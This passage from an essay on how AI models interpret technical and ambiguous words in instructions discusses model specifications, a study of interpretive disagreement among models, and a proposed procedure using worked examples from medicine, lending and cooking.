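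OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as interpret the specific instructions they receive. Loupia (2026) writes in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* that models are now expected to understand the purpose of each instruction before applying it. The revision also adds a subsection on context. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should use earlier conversations and stored memories to help understand what someone wants.

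OpenAI also warns against taking this too far. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage that criticises models that follow instructions only literally and any model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". In Mowshowitz's summary, a model given an ambiguous request should cover the different possibilities if it can, and seek clarification as needed.

Both companies therefore come closest to following the author's intention, treating purpose and context as evidence of it. That seems right for most requests. But these passages don't settle what a model should do when a layperson uses an expert's word and would accept the expert's correction. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the Model Spec's new examples, several considerations already support the same answer, so the examples teach little about difficult cases. The hospice planner would make a better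 example, because following the word's standard meaning would produce a different list from following her purpose.

A published instruction may also fail to change what a model does. Askell and colleagues accept that Claude's behaviour might not always match their document. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that OpenAI built to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec.

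### When models read the same rule differently

Courts have rules for choosing between readings of a law, and researchers have tried giving models similar rules of interpretation. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from an earlier constitution that Anthropic published for Claude. They showed five open models real conversations between people and chatbots, and asked each model whether the chatbot's response complied with a rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that responses must clearly recognise a right to equality and fair treatment, the figure was more than 85%.

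The team then told the models how to interpret the five rules with the most disagreement, using twelve strategies adapted from American law. One strategy was to give words their ordinary meaning, and others called for a broad or a narrow reading. None specifically addressed technical meanings. The models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no strategy.

He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy:

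D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

P(y) is the share of interpreters giving verdict y, which is either "complies" or "doesn't comply". D is 0 when all interpreters agree and 1 when they split evenly. If four of five models give the verdict "complies", D is about 0.72.

They also had a model rewrite five rules to reduce this disagreement. In this test, a single model interpreted the rules, using each of the twelve strategies in turn. On 5,000 new conversations, the average disagreement was between 0.27 and 0.41 for the original rules and below 0.10 for the chosen revisions.

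That is a large improvement in consistency, but some of it may come from changing what a rule requires. One original rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The revised rule only prohibits promoting or condoning them. A lasagne recipe plainly satisfies the revised rule, but interpreters could reasonably disagree about whether it satisfies the original. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but a rulemaker who wanted responses to actively oppose torture would have lost that requirement. The researchers note that consistency doesn't guarantee agreement with the rulemaker's intent.

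Another result suggests that a single model's consistency can be misleading. The five models disagreed with one another on the equality rule in most conversations. Yet one of them, Qwen2.5-32B, gave nearly the same verdicts on that rule under different strategies, and was steadier on it than on any of the other 55. It seems to have had a settled reading of the rule that at least some of the other models didn't share, so a developer who tested only that model would have had no reason to suspect that the rule was unclear.

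An expert definition would probably also reduce disagreement, since experts often define terms more precisely than laypeople do. This is a reason to use one when the instruction's author wants the expert sense, but it isn't evidence that she does.

### Which experts decide what is fair?

The expert default gives little guidance on words such as "fair" and "harmful", because no group has the authority to decide what they apply to. A defender can reply that the default covers only words with recognised experts. But specialists do have technical definitions of some of these evaluative words.

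Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two towns, and 80 applicants from the first town would repay, but only 60 from the second. A program that predicts repayment perfectly would approve 80 applicants from the first town and 60 from the second. Statisticians could call the program fair because it makes no mistakes in either town, or unfair if they use a definition that requires equal approval rates. To equalise the rates, the program would have to refuse people who would repay or approve people who wouldn't.

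Statisticians can prove that the program can't satisfy both definitions here, and the bank should believe them. But this epistemic deference doesn't settle which definition captures fairness. If the bank tells a model to "choose fairly", the model should ask which definition the bank wants, or at least disclose which one it used.

The same word can have experts in one instruction and none in another. If someone asks a model to remove the harmful mushrooms from a list, mycologists and toxicologists are the obvious authorities on what "harmful" means. If someone asks it to remove harmful comments from a website, no group has comparable authority. So a developer can't simply give a model a list of words to interpret in their expert sense, because the model has to consider each word together with the task.

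### A candidate procedure

A model could put these considerations in the following order:

1. If the instruction supplies a definition, use it.
2. Otherwise, use any legal definition that governs the task.
3. Otherwise, use the sense current in the field to which the task belongs.
4. Check the result against the evident purpose of the request.
5. If the possible senses give different results and the stakes are high, ask. If not, go ahead and state which sense the answer uses, and which version of the standard.

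This procedure resembles how courts treat definitions and terms of art, except that a model can often ask the user what they meant before it acts. Four examples of people who might write to a model show where the procedure works and where it needs changing.

Suppose a pathologist asks for this month's malignant tumours. She gives no definition and no law governs the request, so the model uses the pathologists' sense, which fits her evident purpose. It includes the small cancer on the woman's nose and leaves out the benign tumour pressing on the man's brainstem. It can list any cases of DCIS separately. For any thyroid tumours, it should name the edition of the classification it followed, because the boundary has moved more than once.

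Suppose the man with the brainstem tumour uploads his hospital letters and asks, "Is any of this malignant?" The third step gives the answer "no", which is true but might do him serious harm, since he may well be asking whether the tumour could kill him. The check against purpose should catch this. Under the fifth step, the model would then ask him what he means, but a frightened patient shouldn't have to answer a question about word senses when the model could cover both in two sentences. It can tell him that the tumour isn't cancer, but that it may still be dangerous because of where it is, so he should ask his surgeon how urgent treatment is. The procedure should therefore also let the model answer under both senses when it can do so quickly and clearly.

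The loan officer's case raises a different problem. Suppose she works for a bank in the European Union and asks a model to mark the creditworthy mortgage applicants. She attaches the bank's definition, which counts anyone whose house is worth at least twice the loan. Under the first step, a man with no income is creditworthy if his house is valuable enough. But EU mortgage rules generally don't let a lender rely mainly on the value of the house. People can define words as they like for their own purposes, but not to escape a legal duty. The first two steps are therefore in the wrong order whenever the law binds the author. The model should tell the loan officer about the conflict before it marks any applicants.

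In the United States, the legal step would help her less, because Regulation B's definition is circular. The model would then have to rely on the bank's definition, within the legal limits on what lenders may consider.

Finally, suppose a cook asks a model to plan a dessert that uses up the fruit in today's delivery, which contains peaches, plums and tomatoes. This is a cooking task, so the model should leave out the tomatoes. If it deferred to botanists on every word for a plant, it would include them. The cook also doesn't need a note explaining that the model used "fruit" in the culinary sense. The model should state the sense only when whoever wrote the instruction, or someone else who will use the answer, might reasonably have expected another one.

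The stakes can be higher for the same word in a different instruction. If the cook writes "no fruit for table six, he's allergic", the model should ask what the guest is allergic to, because allergies don't follow kitchen categories.

The table compares what each of the four positions would recommend in the original cases.

| Case | Author's intention | Ordinary meaning | Expert meaning | Purpose |
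|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologist: small cancer on the nose | Include | Probably leave out | Include | Include |
| Patient: benign tumour on the brainstem | Probably "it could kill you" | "Yes" | "No" | Explain the danger |
| Loan officer: no income, valuable house | Mark as creditworthy | Unclear | Leave out under EU mortgage rules | Depends on whom the check protects |
| Cook: tomatoes | Leave out | Leave out | Include for a botanist, leave out for a chef | Leave out |

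The expert sense works for the pathologist and, if the law is treated as the relevant authority, for the loan officer. It misleads the patient, and it helps the cook only if the model recognises that chefs are the relevant experts. Following the author's intention works in every case except the loan officer's, because she isn't free to choose what the term means. A model that used the expert sense only when the task clearly belonged to the experts' field would avoid most of these mistakes.

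### When is a question worth asking?

A question costs the author time and may annoy her. In the earlier example, the better of the two senses had an expected harm of 8. Suppose that the author's answer leads the model to the sense she wants nine times out of ten, whichever sense that is. The remaining expected harm is

0.1 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60) = 2

Asking the question therefore removes 6 units of harm, and is worthwhile if it does less harm than that. If the two senses would produce the same list, asking removes no harm. So a model sorting records could apply both senses first and ask only if the lists differ.

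This would also help the model ask a better question. "Which sense of 'malignant' do you mean?" is hard to answer if you don't know the word has two senses, and Kominsky and Keil found that people overestimate what they know about word meanings. The hospice planner could much more easily answer "Three patients have benign tumours that may kill them. Do you want them on the list?"

Conversation can clear up this kind of confusion between people, as it did in the Italian cancer consultations. Neither that study nor Kominsky and Keil's tested a model that asks questions, but it is a reasonable guess that a model's questions would help, and that asking about particular cases would help more than asking about definitions.

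Askell and colleagues want Claude to raise concerns before it starts a task, as a surgeon should decline an operation beforehand rather than stop partway through. For a long list of records, it would make sense for the model to look for ambiguous words first, since changing the definition after 500 records means sorting them again. Companies also run models in automated systems where nobody is there to answer questions. The model can then put the records it is unsure about in a separate group for someone to review later.

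A model may also know which sense a user wants because of something she told it in private. Loupia describes an example from the revised Model Spec in which a user asks ChatGPT to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT shouldn't mention the pregnancy she revealed in another conversation. Similarly, knowing that a user has cancer may help a model interpret her request, but the model shouldn't mention her diagnosis to explain its interpretation in a document her colleagues will read.

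### Glossaries and retrieval

An organisation that uses the same terms every day can avoid most of these questions by writing a glossary. It matters who writes it, because in Wu and Xiao's experiment with an invented vocabulary, the source's definitions helped DeepSeek far more than DeepSeek's own explanations did. A hospital should therefore get its entry for "malignant" from its pathologists rather than rely on a model's unchecked draft. The benefit may be smaller in practice, since definitions helped less with real contracts.

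A useful entry would include examples and rules for difficult cases as well as a definition, because models in the codebook experiments did better when researchers added them. The hospital's entry might state that a malignant tumour invades nearby tissue or can spread, that a tumour can be deadly without being malignant, and that the list should show DCIS separately. It should also give its date and the classification it follows, so that someone notices when pathologists revise that classification.

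The glossary helps only if the relevant entry reaches the model. Many systems use *retrieval*, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages that seem most relevant to a request. Wu and Xiao found that these passages often leave out the definition the model needs, which may be on a different page from the clause that best matches the question. When a request contains a term that an organisation has already defined, attaching the glossary entry automatically would be more reliable.

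Retrieval has a clearer advantage when a public standard has changed since the model was trained. A model trained on old thyroid reports could look up the current classification and avoid calling a NIFTP a carcinoma. But a search for "malignant" may return newspaper articles and patient leaflets along with the pathologists' standard, so the model still has to identify whose usage applies.
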